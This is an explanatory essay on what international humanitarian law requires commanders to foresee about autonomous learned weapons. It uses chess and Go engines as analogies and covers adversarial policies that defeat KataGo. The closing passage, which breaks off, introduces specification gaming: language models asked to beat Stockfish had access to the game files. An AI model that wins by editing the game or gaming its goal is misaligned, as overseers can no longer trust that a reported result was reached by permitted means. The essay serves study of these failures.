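# Predicting what a learning weapon will do and predicting what it will cause under the law of war

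## Two kinds of prediction, and what the rules of war say about foresight

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how people fight armed conflicts. Its main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, and the only objects they may attack are military objectives, meaning objects that contribute to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. An attack on a lawful target can still kill civilians or destroy their homes. The Protocol permits this incidental harm as long as it is not excessive compared with the military gain.

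Commanders have to apply nearly all of these rules before they know what an attack will do, so the rules depend heavily on foresight. With a rifle or a howitzer, foresight mostly requires understanding ballistics and knowing who is near the target. It is harder with an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The system treats something as a target when sensor readings match a pattern called a target profile, so the person who launched it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes IHL, reports that armed forces already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often under human supervision. It adds that the constraints on where armed forces use them, and against what targets,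 have begun to loosen, and it calls for new binding rules.

A learned system's behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and even the engineers who built it may be unable to trace why it responded to a given input as it did. Nobody can write out its responses in advance. That alone does not settle whether a commander may lawfully use it, because foreseeing what a weapon will do is different from foreseeing what it will cause, and the law might require either.

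### Action prediction and outcome prediction

Action prediction means saying in advance which specific move, route, moment or target a system will select. Outcome prediction means saying in advance, with a stated confidence, that the results of using the system will fall within stated bounds.

In symbols, let $s$ be the situation the system faces and $A$ the action it takes. Someone who can do action prediction can name a particular action $a^*$ for which

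$$P(A = a^* \mid s) \approx 1.$$

For outcome prediction, let $E$ be the effects of using the system and $C$ the conditions under which someone uses it (the area, the duration, the kind of target, who else is around). Let $L$ be the lawful bounds, the set of results that the law of war permits in an attack: only military objectives attacked, and civilian harm not excessive. Then the claim is

$$P(E \in L \mid C) \geq 1 - \varepsilon,$$

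where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of an unlawful result that one is prepared to accept.

Being able to predict what a system will do does not imply being able to predict what it will cause, or vice versa. Someone who lets a dog off its lead in a fenced garden cannot say which way it will run or where it will dig, but can be nearly certain that it will still be in the garden ten minutes later. A lawn sprinkler on a timer moves predictably, starting at six every morning and sweeping the same arc, but whether it soaks a pedestrian depends on who is on the pavement at the time.

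The law of total probability shows how the two fit together:

$$P(E \in L \mid C) = \sum_a P(A = a \mid C)\, P(E \in L \mid a, C).$$

If every action the system might plausibly take has a high chance of a lawful result, the overall chance of a lawful result is high, regardless of how likely each action is. Suppose a weapon patrolling open sea is equally likely to strike any one of twenty enemy warships, and each possible strike has a 99% chance of being lawful. The best guess about which ship it will hit has a 5% chance of being right, but the prediction that the strike will be lawful has a 99% chance. Now suppose a missile will almost certainly fly to the coordinates its crew entered, but there is an even chance that so many families are sheltering in the building there that the harm would be excessive. The missile's action is almost perfectly predictable, but the chance of a lawful result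 is about 50%.

Predicting a system's action helps predict whether the result will be lawful if we also know what that action is likely to cause. If the system takes action $a^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and that action has a lawful result with probability at least $1-\eta$, then the result is lawful with probability at least $(1-\delta)(1-\eta)$, which is at least $1-\delta-\eta$. An air force can ordinarily plan a guided-bomb strike this way because the planners know where the bomb will go and find out what is there. They therefore have both kinds of prediction and don't need to distinguish them. When the machine picks the target, planners can predict its action without being able to predict the result.

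The weakness of outcome prediction is that it depends entirely on $C$. Confidence that a weapon will behave acceptably over open sea is no evidence that it will do so in a harbour full of ferries. The lawful bounds also change with the circumstances. For example, a strike on a depot may be lawful at night but unlawful when the depot is full of civilian workers.

### Rules on the weapon

Some provisions of the Protocol concern a weapon itself, before anyone has a particular attack in mind. Of these, only Article 36 creates a procedure. As printed in ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, it requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether the Protocol, or any other rule of international law that binds the state, would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The state, through whatever authority it appoints to carry out this legal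 review, must therefore foresee whether uses of the weapon would be unlawful, and it may do so years before the first shot.

Lawyers describe the uses that a review must cover as the weapon's "normal or expected use", a phrase that comes from the ICRC's Commentary on the Protocol, not from the article itself. ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* quotes the passage: a state need only judge the weapon in its normal or expected use, and does not have to "foresee or analyse all possible misuses", because people can misuse almost any weapon. An ICRC factsheet concludes that reviewers must examine how the armed forces expect to use the weapon as well as its design, so they have to know $C$ in the notation above.

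The Commentary's exemption covers misuse, which is something a person does with a weapon. If a learned system does something nobody anticipated while its operators are following the manual exactly, no one has misused it, and the behaviour is part of its normal use. The exemption therefore gives a reviewer no grounds for ignoring odd behaviour by the software, though it does mean the reviewer need not consider every way a reckless commander might use the weapon.

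Article 36 binds only parties to the Protocol. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study, note that states have not recognised it as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, although many treat such reviews as good practice. The prohibitions that a reviewer checks against apply more widely. The most important is set out in Article 51(4), reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, which bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, if it uses a method or means of combat that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective", or if it uses one "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". *Rule 12* of the ICRC's study of customary law treats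 the same definition as binding in both international and civil wars.

The two "cannot" clauses supply the test for a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature. Lawyers disagree on whether this general rule is enough to make a weapon illegal or whether a specific treaty or customary ban is needed. According to Bruun and colleagues, reviewers consider the expected effects of the payload and their scale in time and space, how the weapon delivers the payload, whether anyone could direct it against a specific target, and its intended use. The ICRC's Commentary gives bacteria as a clear example of a weapon that fails the test, along with the poisoning of drinking water. Article 35(3) also bans weapons that "may be expected" to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, which again requires a forecast of effects.

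The International Court of Justice dealt with effects of this sort in its 1996 advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. The Court held that states may never use weapons "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets", a passage that Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, take as the source of the weapon-level rule. As Hua (2020) reads the opinion in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, the Court found nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the rules against indiscriminate harm and unnecessary suffering because nobody can contain their destructive force "in either space or time". The Court left open whether a state could lawfully use them in an extreme case of self-defence in which its survival is at stake.

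A nuclear bomb's behaviour is easy to predict. Its crew can say precisely when and where it will explode, and physicists can forecast the blast and heat tolerably well, though the fallout less so. But in most places the forecast effects lie far outside the lawful bounds. So $P(E \in L \mid C)$ can be low either because a weapon's effects are unpredictable or because they are predictably unlawful. The legal experts whom Bruun and colleagues assembled in Stockholm in November 2022 gave a similar example, an autonomous weapon that attacks everything that moves. One can foresee what it will do, at least in general terms, and it is unlawful for that reason.

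### Rules on each attack

Most weapons pass the review, and the legal question is then how people use them. Kwik and Van Engers give the example of precision-guided munitions, which are among the most discriminate weapons, fired at an entire civilian neighbourhood because one apartment holds a weapons store. The attack is unlawful even though the weapon is lawful. The ICRC's Commentary makes the same point about Article 51(4): a means of combat that is legitimate in some situations can have effects in others that breach the Protocol's limits, and using it there makes the attack indiscriminate. The words "cannot be limited" therefore apply both when a reviewer asks whether a weapon's effects can stay limited under any realistic conditions and when a commander asks whether they will stay limited in a particular attack.

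The remaining part of Article 51(4), on attacks "not directed at a specific military objective", belongs wholly to the individual attack. A gunner who fires a shell blindly breaks it even if the shell happens to hit a tank. What the attacker has to foresee is where the force will fall and that a military objective will be there. (How specific "specific" must be is disputed for weapons that choose among many possible targets.)

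Article 51(5)(b) contains the rule of proportionality. It classes an attack as indiscriminate if it "may be expected" to kill or injure civilians, or damage their property, to an extent that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker has to forecast both the harm to civilians and the military gain before attacking, so an attack that turns out much worse than anyone could reasonably have expected does not breach the rule for that reason alone.

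Article 57(2)(a) places three duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military, take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods so as to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm, and refrain from launching any attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm. Several people within one command can share these duties, for instance a commander who decides whether a precaution is feasible and a unit that delivers the warning. They need this foresight when they plan and decide, although a separate duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues after that. A machine cannot legally take over any of these duties. The governments that discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva agreed in 2019 that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, not on machines.

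The verification duty is strict, despite the word "feasible". According to the Commentary, a commander identifying a target must seek more information "even if there is only slight doubt". Bruun and colleagues propose this as a starting point for working out how much uncertainty the law tolerates, but note that nobody has settled how it applies to a weapon that identifies targets itself.

The word "expected" is also ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters more for learned systems than for artillery. Suppose one attack will certainly kill two civilians, while another has a 1% chance of killing two hundred and will otherwise kill nobody. The average toll is two for both. A planner who wants no more than a 5% chance of exceeding ten deaths would accept either attack, but one who tolerates only a 0.1% chance would reject the second. The Protocol offers no method for choosing between the average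 and the risk of an extreme outcome. Kwik and Van Engers warn that with opaque software nobody can rule out a fringe scenario, possibly a very unexpected one, that produces a bad output. If they are right, a low average may conceal the risk that a commander ought to worry about.

The best-known test of whose expectation counts comes from the 2003 trial judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo. The judges examined whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's actual circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under this objective standard, neither the attacker's sincere belief nor hindsight settles the matter. Because the case was a criminal one, the judges also required for guilt that the accused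 launched the attack wilfully and knew of the circumstances that gave rise to the expectation. Some of the experts at the Stockholm workshop advised against carrying such mental elements over from criminal law into IHL, so the part of the Galić test that bears on what any attacker must foresee is the reasonable person's expectation.

That half fits the more general view, reported by Bruun and colleagues, that commanders decide in good faith on the information reasonably available to them at the time and cannot realistically be expected to be certain. For a learned weapon, that information would plausibly include its test results, its known failures and the conditions under which its makers tested it. Because the standard presumes a reasonably well-informed reader of this information, a commander who never read it would have no defence. The standard does not obviously require commanders to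 understand the inner workings of the network, which even the best-informed person might be unable to interpret.

Bruun and colleagues point out that the user of an autonomous weapon has to forecast even its first-order effect, the application of force to a target. In the older argument about explosive weapons in cities, the attacker knows what the shell is aimed at, and lawyers dispute how far the attacker must foresee knock-on effects, such as a hospital losing its water supply.

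### "Predictability" as a label

None of these provisions contains the word "predictable". They use "cannot be directed", "cannot be limited", "may be expected" and "anticipated", and people who discuss autonomous weapons use "foreseeability requirement" as a label for what these rules jointly require. Bruun and colleagues state that IHL does not expressly set any required level of reliability or predictability, such as a maximum failure rate, so no treaty gives a value for $\varepsilon$. Some states and experts have proposed that a user should be "reasonably certain" or "sufficiently certain" of the effects.

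Writers on military AI also separate technical unpredictability, which concerns whether a system will perform in the field as it did in testing, from user unpredictability, which concerns whether the person using it can foresee its likely effects in a given place and mission. Both are closer to outcome prediction than to action prediction, since a system can match its test performance exactly without anyone being able to name its next target. The Stockholm workshop's list of what a user should know is also closer to outcome prediction. It includes the categories of persons or objects the weapon could attack in its period and area of operation, the factors that influence whether and when it will attack, the features of the environment that could disturb it, how and when the user can intervene, the risk of malfunction or misidentification, and anything else that bears on the lawfulness of the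 attack. It does not include the particular target or the moment of attack. The workshop's 27 legal experts spoke under a rule of confidentiality, and their views are not law. They also disagreed on whether a user must foresee only what the weapon will attack or also when and where.

Alan Schuller's 2017 article, which Hua largely endorses, states the outcome reading most clearly. Schuller's test is whether it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with IHL, and he says explicitly that only the behaviour relevant to compliance must be predictable. Hua accepts this test as a minimum and adds a duty to do better where feasible, arguing that the law permits no more harm than military necessity requires. Schuller requires $\varepsilon$ to be below some reasonable ceiling and Hua requires it to be as small as feasible, but neither requires action prediction.

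Kwik and Van Engers, drawing on the lawyers Louise Doswald-Beck and Rebecca Crootof, give the opposing reading that a weapon is not under adequate control, and the law forbids it, unless the chance that it will "perform in an unforeseeable way" is remote at most. How strict this test is depends on what "perform" means. If it covers any action that nobody foresaw, hardly any learned system in a complicated environment could pass, however harmless its surprises. If it covers only effects outside the lawful bounds, the test amounts to an outcome prediction with a very small $\varepsilon$. Kwik and Van Engers seem to need the narrower sense, since they accept that no weapon has ever been perfectly accurate and that a commander in the field cannot audit an algorithm. They write that the commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in that situation, enough to estimate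 whether the attack will be indiscriminate or disproportionate.

They still conclude that fully opaque systems could not meet the law's demands, and their reason is a challenge to the outcome reading. Test results support a forecast only if the battlefield resembles the test, and a user who has no idea why a system behaves as it does has little basis for judging whether the two are alike. Lewis (2022), in *On 'Responsible AI' in War*, goes further, arguing that because international law presupposes human agents, people must be able to understand and assess any use of AI in armed conflict. On that view, a well-supported $\varepsilon$ would not be enough by itself. However, Lewis presents this requirement as arguably necessary for respecting the law, not as the wording of any article.

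## The chess engine whose moves cannot be foreseen but whose result can

Predicting an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it works best in board games, and people were arguing about it decades before a computer beat a chess champion. In May 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener disputed the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers have not put in. His counterexample, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, was a program for checkers. He explained that the simplest game-playing machines give fixed numerical weights to things like pieces gained and mobility, calculate a total for each legal move, and play the move with the highest total. A learning machine also stops from time to time to review past games, and adjusts the weights to fit the won games better than the lost ones. After ten to twenty hours of this, the checkers machines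 could beat the person who had programmed them, with tactics that might be quite unforeseen.

Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine. He worried that they would understand it only after it had finished its task, when criticism would no longer help.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. He insisted that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

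Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than their tone suggests. Samuel was right that the checkers program aimed at winning only because a person had set it up that way, and Wiener was right that this person could not foresee its tactics.

### Why nobody can name the next move

A club player who could predict exactly which move a top chess engine would make in any position could play the same moves herself and be as strong as the engine. Club players are nowhere near that strong, so they can't predict its moves this well. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on an explanatory wiki, applies this reasoning to the engine's builders. Anyone who writes a program that plays superhuman chess gives up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

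A second copy of the same engine, with the same settings and the same amount of search, will normally return the same move, so the builders can find out what it will play by running it, though not by thinking about chess. A reviewer can likewise feed weapons software recorded sensor data and see how it responds. In the field, however, often nobody knows beforehand what data the weapon will receive. That kind of unpredictability is not a sign of skill, because a badly built weapon in a cluttered street has as much of it as an excellent one.

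The best-known statement of the argument concerns Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In their handbook chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain that its programmers could not store a good move for every position. There are far too many positions, and the stored moves would have been no better than the programmers' own play, which was below champion level. The programmers therefore gave up predicting how Deep Blue would reply to, say, a particular attack on its king, but they had justified confidence that its moves would tend to lead to positions that the rules count as wins.

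Bostrom and Yudkowsky, writing about general-purpose AI rather than weapons, recognised how odd this kind of assurance sounds. They imagine an engineer who has no idea how his aeroplane will fly, or even whether it will flap its wings, but who promises that the design is very safe. They argue that no other guarantee may be possible for a machine working on unforeseen problems, but that people then need a way to tell a trustworthy assurance from wishful thinking. They propose checking what the system is trying to do, because nobody can check its behaviour in every situation.

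### The same guess about the move, a different one about the result

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, had earlier treated the question as a puzzle about evidence. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, he compares Kasparov with an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is a weak player, so he would guess that either man's next move would be whichever one looked best to Yudkowsky himself. His belief that Kasparov is better is a belief that Kasparov would probably win if the two played each other.

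The essay's other example is a ride to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but is sure of arriving. That confidence requires knowing that the driver wants to reach the airport, drives and plans well enough, and knows the city.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. For each position, a person assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. The person's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both machines, but they expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Under the law of total probability, this difference comes entirely from the chance of a win given each move, because the probabilities of the moves themselves are identical. A surprising move from Deep Blue should make the person less confident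 of winning, because it probably comes from something they missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky was treating something ordinary as mysterious. A LessWrong commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that a pinball's path is hard to calculate, although everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole. Another said that with a thermostat set to 20°C, he could predict the room's temperature indefinitely but not when the heating would come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

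These objections are good, and they are useful for thinking about weapons. The pinball forecast relies on the slope and the walls, and the thermostat forecast relies on a sensor that keeps correcting errors, so neither requires a clever machine. Confidence in a weapon that can only reach an empty patch of sea is like the pinball forecast. It would still be justified if the software turned out to be rather stupid, whereas confidence in a chess engine would not.

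### Putting a number on the result

Chess has a standard way to express such confidence. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating that rises with good results and falls with bad ones. If players $a$ and $b$ have ratings $R_a$ and $R_b$, the expected score of $a$ is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}},$$

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a 400-point advantage gives about 0.91. With an 800-point advantage the exponent is −2, so

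$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 0.01} \approx 0.99.$$

The formula doesn't use the board position or the moves. White has twenty legal first moves, so a spectator who knows the ratings and the rules but no strategy can only give each a 5% chance. That spectator can still expect the stronger player to score 99 points in 100 games.

An expected score isn't quite a probability of winning, because a score of 99 out of 100 could mean 99 wins and a loss or 98 wins and two draws. Someone who cares only about avoiding defeat would want to know which.

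*Chess and Informatics* gives the score of Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov as 3.5–2.5, which corresponds to an advantage of only about 58 points under the Elo formula. A year earlier Deep Blue had lost to him 4–2, as Arbital's *Deep Blue* records, which corresponds to a deficit of about 120 points. Six games are very little evidence either way. The programmers could be sure that Deep Blue's search aimed at winning positions, but they can't have been 99% sure that it would win the match. The result is much easier to foresee with present-day engines, which *Four Data Science Curveballs* describes as vastly stronger than all human players even on ordinary hardware.

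### Move 37

A famous surprise of this kind came in Go, in March 2016, when DeepMind's learned system AlphaGo played the Korean champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. On its 37th move in the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where convention favoured the third or fourth. Some commentators at first took the move for a mistake. DeepMind later reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. The stone turned out to be well placed for the fighting that followed, and AlphaGo won the game.

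One in ten thousand is a very poor prediction of Move 37, but AlphaGo still won, as it had been trained to do. Few people had forecast that result. Lee expected to win comfortably, and AlphaGo's only published match against a professional was against the European champion, Fan Hui. Move 37 shows that an action nobody would have predicted can serve the intended result, but it is weaker evidence that anyone had a well-founded forecast of that result beforehand.

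In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, written during the match, Yudkowsky (2016) explained why strong players had misread the games. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning rather than its margin, so a board could look even to professionals while Lee's chances shrank. When AlphaGo's move differed from the one a human thought best, Yudkowsky advised concluding that the human was wrong. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note saying that the loss partly invalidated the piece, and that AlphaGo seemed to mix moves too clever for people to understand with a few that really were stupid.

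That mixture makes a weapon hard to supervise. An operator who sees the system do something strange may have only seconds to decide which kind of strangeness it is, and a stop button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Wiener had compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which patients' muscles work but they fall because they can't sense where their limbs are.

### From the board to the battlefield

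Wiener applied the comparison to war in the same 1960 article. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day program "the pushing of the button in a new push-button war". The machines would have to learn from war games, he wrote, because gathering enough real experience would probably wipe out humanity, and the techniques would have changed by then anyway. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, a machine could well find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed the country's survival.

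He concluded that if people use a machine that acts too fast and irrevocably for them to interrupt, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

The chess forecast is sound because the rules are fixed, both players have full information, the goal is exact, the engine has a long record against comparable opponents, and pieces lost along the way don't count against the winner. War differs on all five points, though some of the differences are more serious than others.

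The rules of chess don't change during a game, and both players have to follow them. In war, an enemy can make moves that were not possible when the engineers tested the weapon, such as building a new kind of decoy or switching off the radar that the target profile depends on. Wiener observed that neither chess nor war has a complete theory, so the lack of one doesn't distinguish them.

War also lacks the full information available in chess. Matt Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, gives an invented example in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* (2016). An autonomous weapon ordered to strike sniper nests fires on a house because houses with similar features had often held snipers in an earlier war, and it kills ten civilians. Soldiers who knew the street could have said that a sniper was unlikely to be there, since glare from a glass building spoils the view when patrols pass, but the weapon had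 no data on glare. Poker programs have beaten professionals without seeing their cards, so hidden information alone doesn't prevent outcome prediction. But poker players know exactly which 52 cards are in the deck, and nobody has a comparable list of what a city contains.

A weapon's goal is harder to specify than a chess engine's. Checkmate has an exact definition that a program can test for, but no one has such a test for a military objective or for excessive civilian harm. Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that a designer can specify good behaviour by its consequences only if the system itself works out the consequences of what it does. Deep Blue did this for chess positions, but a weapon that fires when sensor readings match a target profile does not work out what harm it will cause to civilians. In that respect it is closer to their example of a toaster, which will heat a cloth as readily as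 bread. The Deep Blue argument therefore gives no reason for confidence in such a weapon, and any confidence has to come from where and when people use it.

As for the record, chess is unusually well supplied. *Chess and Informatics* traces results between programs and strong players back to a bet of 1968, when David Levy, an International Master, wagered $1,000 that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet by 4.5–1.5 in 1978. Game records are public and precise. To see what a weapon would need, suppose that testers run $n$ independent trials under realistic conditions without a single unlawful result. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $\varepsilon$, they need

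$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \leq 0.05.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a weapon fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing the same for 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. If the enemy changes tactics, or the weapon moves to a different sort of town, the old trials become much weaker evidence. Scherer adds that when weapons go on learning in service, two units of the same model may have learned different things, so an officer would need to know the history of the particular unit as well as the type.

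The last difference seems the most serious under the law. A chess engine may give up its queen and most of its pawns and still win. In war, the losses along the way include people, and the law judges each attack separately. Each attack in a campaign is therefore more like a separate game than a move in one. If each of 100 independent attacks has a 99% chance of a lawful result, there is a 63% chance that at least one result will be unlawful.

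Commanders can narrow several of these gaps between chess and war by choosing the conditions in which they use the weapon. Against warships on the open sea, with no civilian traffic nearby, the information is better, the goal is simpler, and less can be harmed along the way. In a city street, almost none of the reasons we can predict a chess engine's result still apply.

Scherer explains that foreseeability is a concept from the law of negligence and at most a side issue for command responsibility, the most obvious way to hold someone to account for the ten deaths under the law of war. A commander is criminally responsible for a subordinate's violation only if he knew or should have known that it would occur, and Scherer takes this to require actual information pointing to that type of violation. In his example, the general, the major and the lieutenant had all used the same model before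 without incident. The good record that would support predicting the outcome before the attack therefore makes it hard to convict anyone afterwards. Scherer concludes that the present rules on command responsibility cannot ensure human accountability and that states need to amend or replace them. His argument concerns punishment, however, and those who plan an attack must still verify targets and take precautions whether or not a court could convict them.

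## Game-playing systems that lost, or won by forbidden means

A forecast that a strong program will win can go wrong because the program loses, or because it wins by doing something its operators would never have allowed. Researchers have produced both failures in board games, where such forecasts have the most evidence.

### The program that beat KataGo and lost to amateurs

KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead through the promising continuations. Programmers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. In 2022 KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public, and with 4,096 visits per move it was already much stronger than the best human players.

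In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games, because the researchers wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but could not inspect its weights. They started with early versions of KataGo, then moved to later versions and let KataGo search longer as the attacker's results improved.

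The attacker could come close to predicting KataGo's moves, as can anyone who is able to run a copy of the program. Wang and colleagues used these predictions to make KataGo lose, although everyone else relied on the prediction that it would win.

Go ends when both players pass. Their first attacker exploited this by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the rules that computer Go uses. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. After its last move, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%, when the true figure was about 1%. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

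Researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired KataGo, and it exploited a different weakness. With KataGo limited to 4,096 visits per move, the attacker won 96% of 1,052 games against the repaired version and 97% of 1,000 games against the original. Even at ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on high-end home hardware, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

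The attacker plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and when the team let the public play it on an online server for a month, it earned a beginner's rank over more than 2,300 games. So amateurs beat the attacker, professionals beat amateurs, KataGo beats professionals, and the attacker beats KataGo. The Elo formula cannot represent this cycle because it gives each player a single rating. By that formula, KataGo should have scored more than 99 points in 100 games against an opponent of beginner's rank, but it scored about 3 against the attacker.

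### How the losing positions arise

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which KataGo searched 1,600 visits per move. The attacker opened with poor moves, and KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the attacker began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. Players would normally judge this group dead, meaning unable to avoid capture. Elsewhere the attacker played near the edge and left the centre to KataGo.

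KataGo's stones gradually formed a ring around the dead group. From move 74, the attacker spent more than a hundred moves surrounding that ring from the outside. KataGo could have saved it with simple moves until move 189, and the analyst thought a player with only a few months' experience might have found them. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that programs of this kind struggle to judge ring-shaped groups, which are very rare in ordinary games. In most of the games the attacker won, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for much of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. A supervisor who relied on that estimate for warning would have learned of the danger too late to act.

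People could set the trap too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's game records and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server, a version of KataGo that the team had not built. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Others have since used ring attacks to beat several other leading Go programs. The attacking program itself was much less successful against Go programs it had never trained against, winning only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo.

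KataGo had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals used it every day, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. A tester could have run the 3,000 trials needed for a 0.1% failure rate against strong human opponents, and the result would have been correct for such opponents. In the notation used earlier, the attacker changed $C$. By the standard of the reasonably well-informed person, a user could reasonably have forecast a win in 2021. After the researchers published the attack, the same forecast against an opponent who might know about it would have been careless.

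### Attempts to close the gap

In December 2022, Wu began repairing KataGo by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which an opponent was already setting the trap. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that searched only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about 50% more computing, and it recovered much of its strength with a slightly different ring.

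Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on ring positions for much longer. They also ran a nine-round arms race, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. Finally, they trained a Go program that used a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which mainly processes local patterns. The table gives the attackers' results against each defender. The figures for 2022 and May 2023 come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from Tseng and colleagues.

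| Defender | Visits per move | Games the ring attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with the newest attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

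Each attacker received new training against its defender, so the rows don't measure a steady trend. The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, reports that the attacker that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version won 27% when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits. Another attacker, trained from an early checkpoint against the final defender from the arms race, won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096.

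KataGo also remained vulnerable to other traps after training on one. Tseng and colleagues found one that works against the December 2023 version, which they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from capturing one back. The attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched longer.

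Tseng and colleagues concluded that defending against any fixed attack is easy, but defending against an opponent who keeps looking for new ones is not. The variations that defeated the retrained programs look trivial to human players, who can learn the general idea of a ring from a few examples. Because the transformer program was also vulnerable to the attack, they suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only an opponent with the same blind spots.

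Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed the two kinds of network and trained the result on human games. They started 720 games from openings that already contained a ring. The attacker beat a conventional network in 70% of them and the mixed one in 24%. This is an improvement, but they tested only the original 2022 attacker, and the earlier defences had also done well against old attackers before losing to new ones.

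The other approach replaces self-play with training against a population of opponents, which Wang and colleagues had suggested might help. Experiments in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in a two-player fighting game. The resulting programs were generally harder to exploit than one trained by conventional means, but a purpose-trained attacker still beat each of them more than half the time. People could also beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as blocking while crouched and kicking low at the right moment.

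### Winning by editing the game

The other failure is specification gaming, which means meeting the stated goal of a task in a way its designers did not intend. It appears in games when a system can do more than make legal moves. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for it by asking language models to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. The models could also access the files that held the game.

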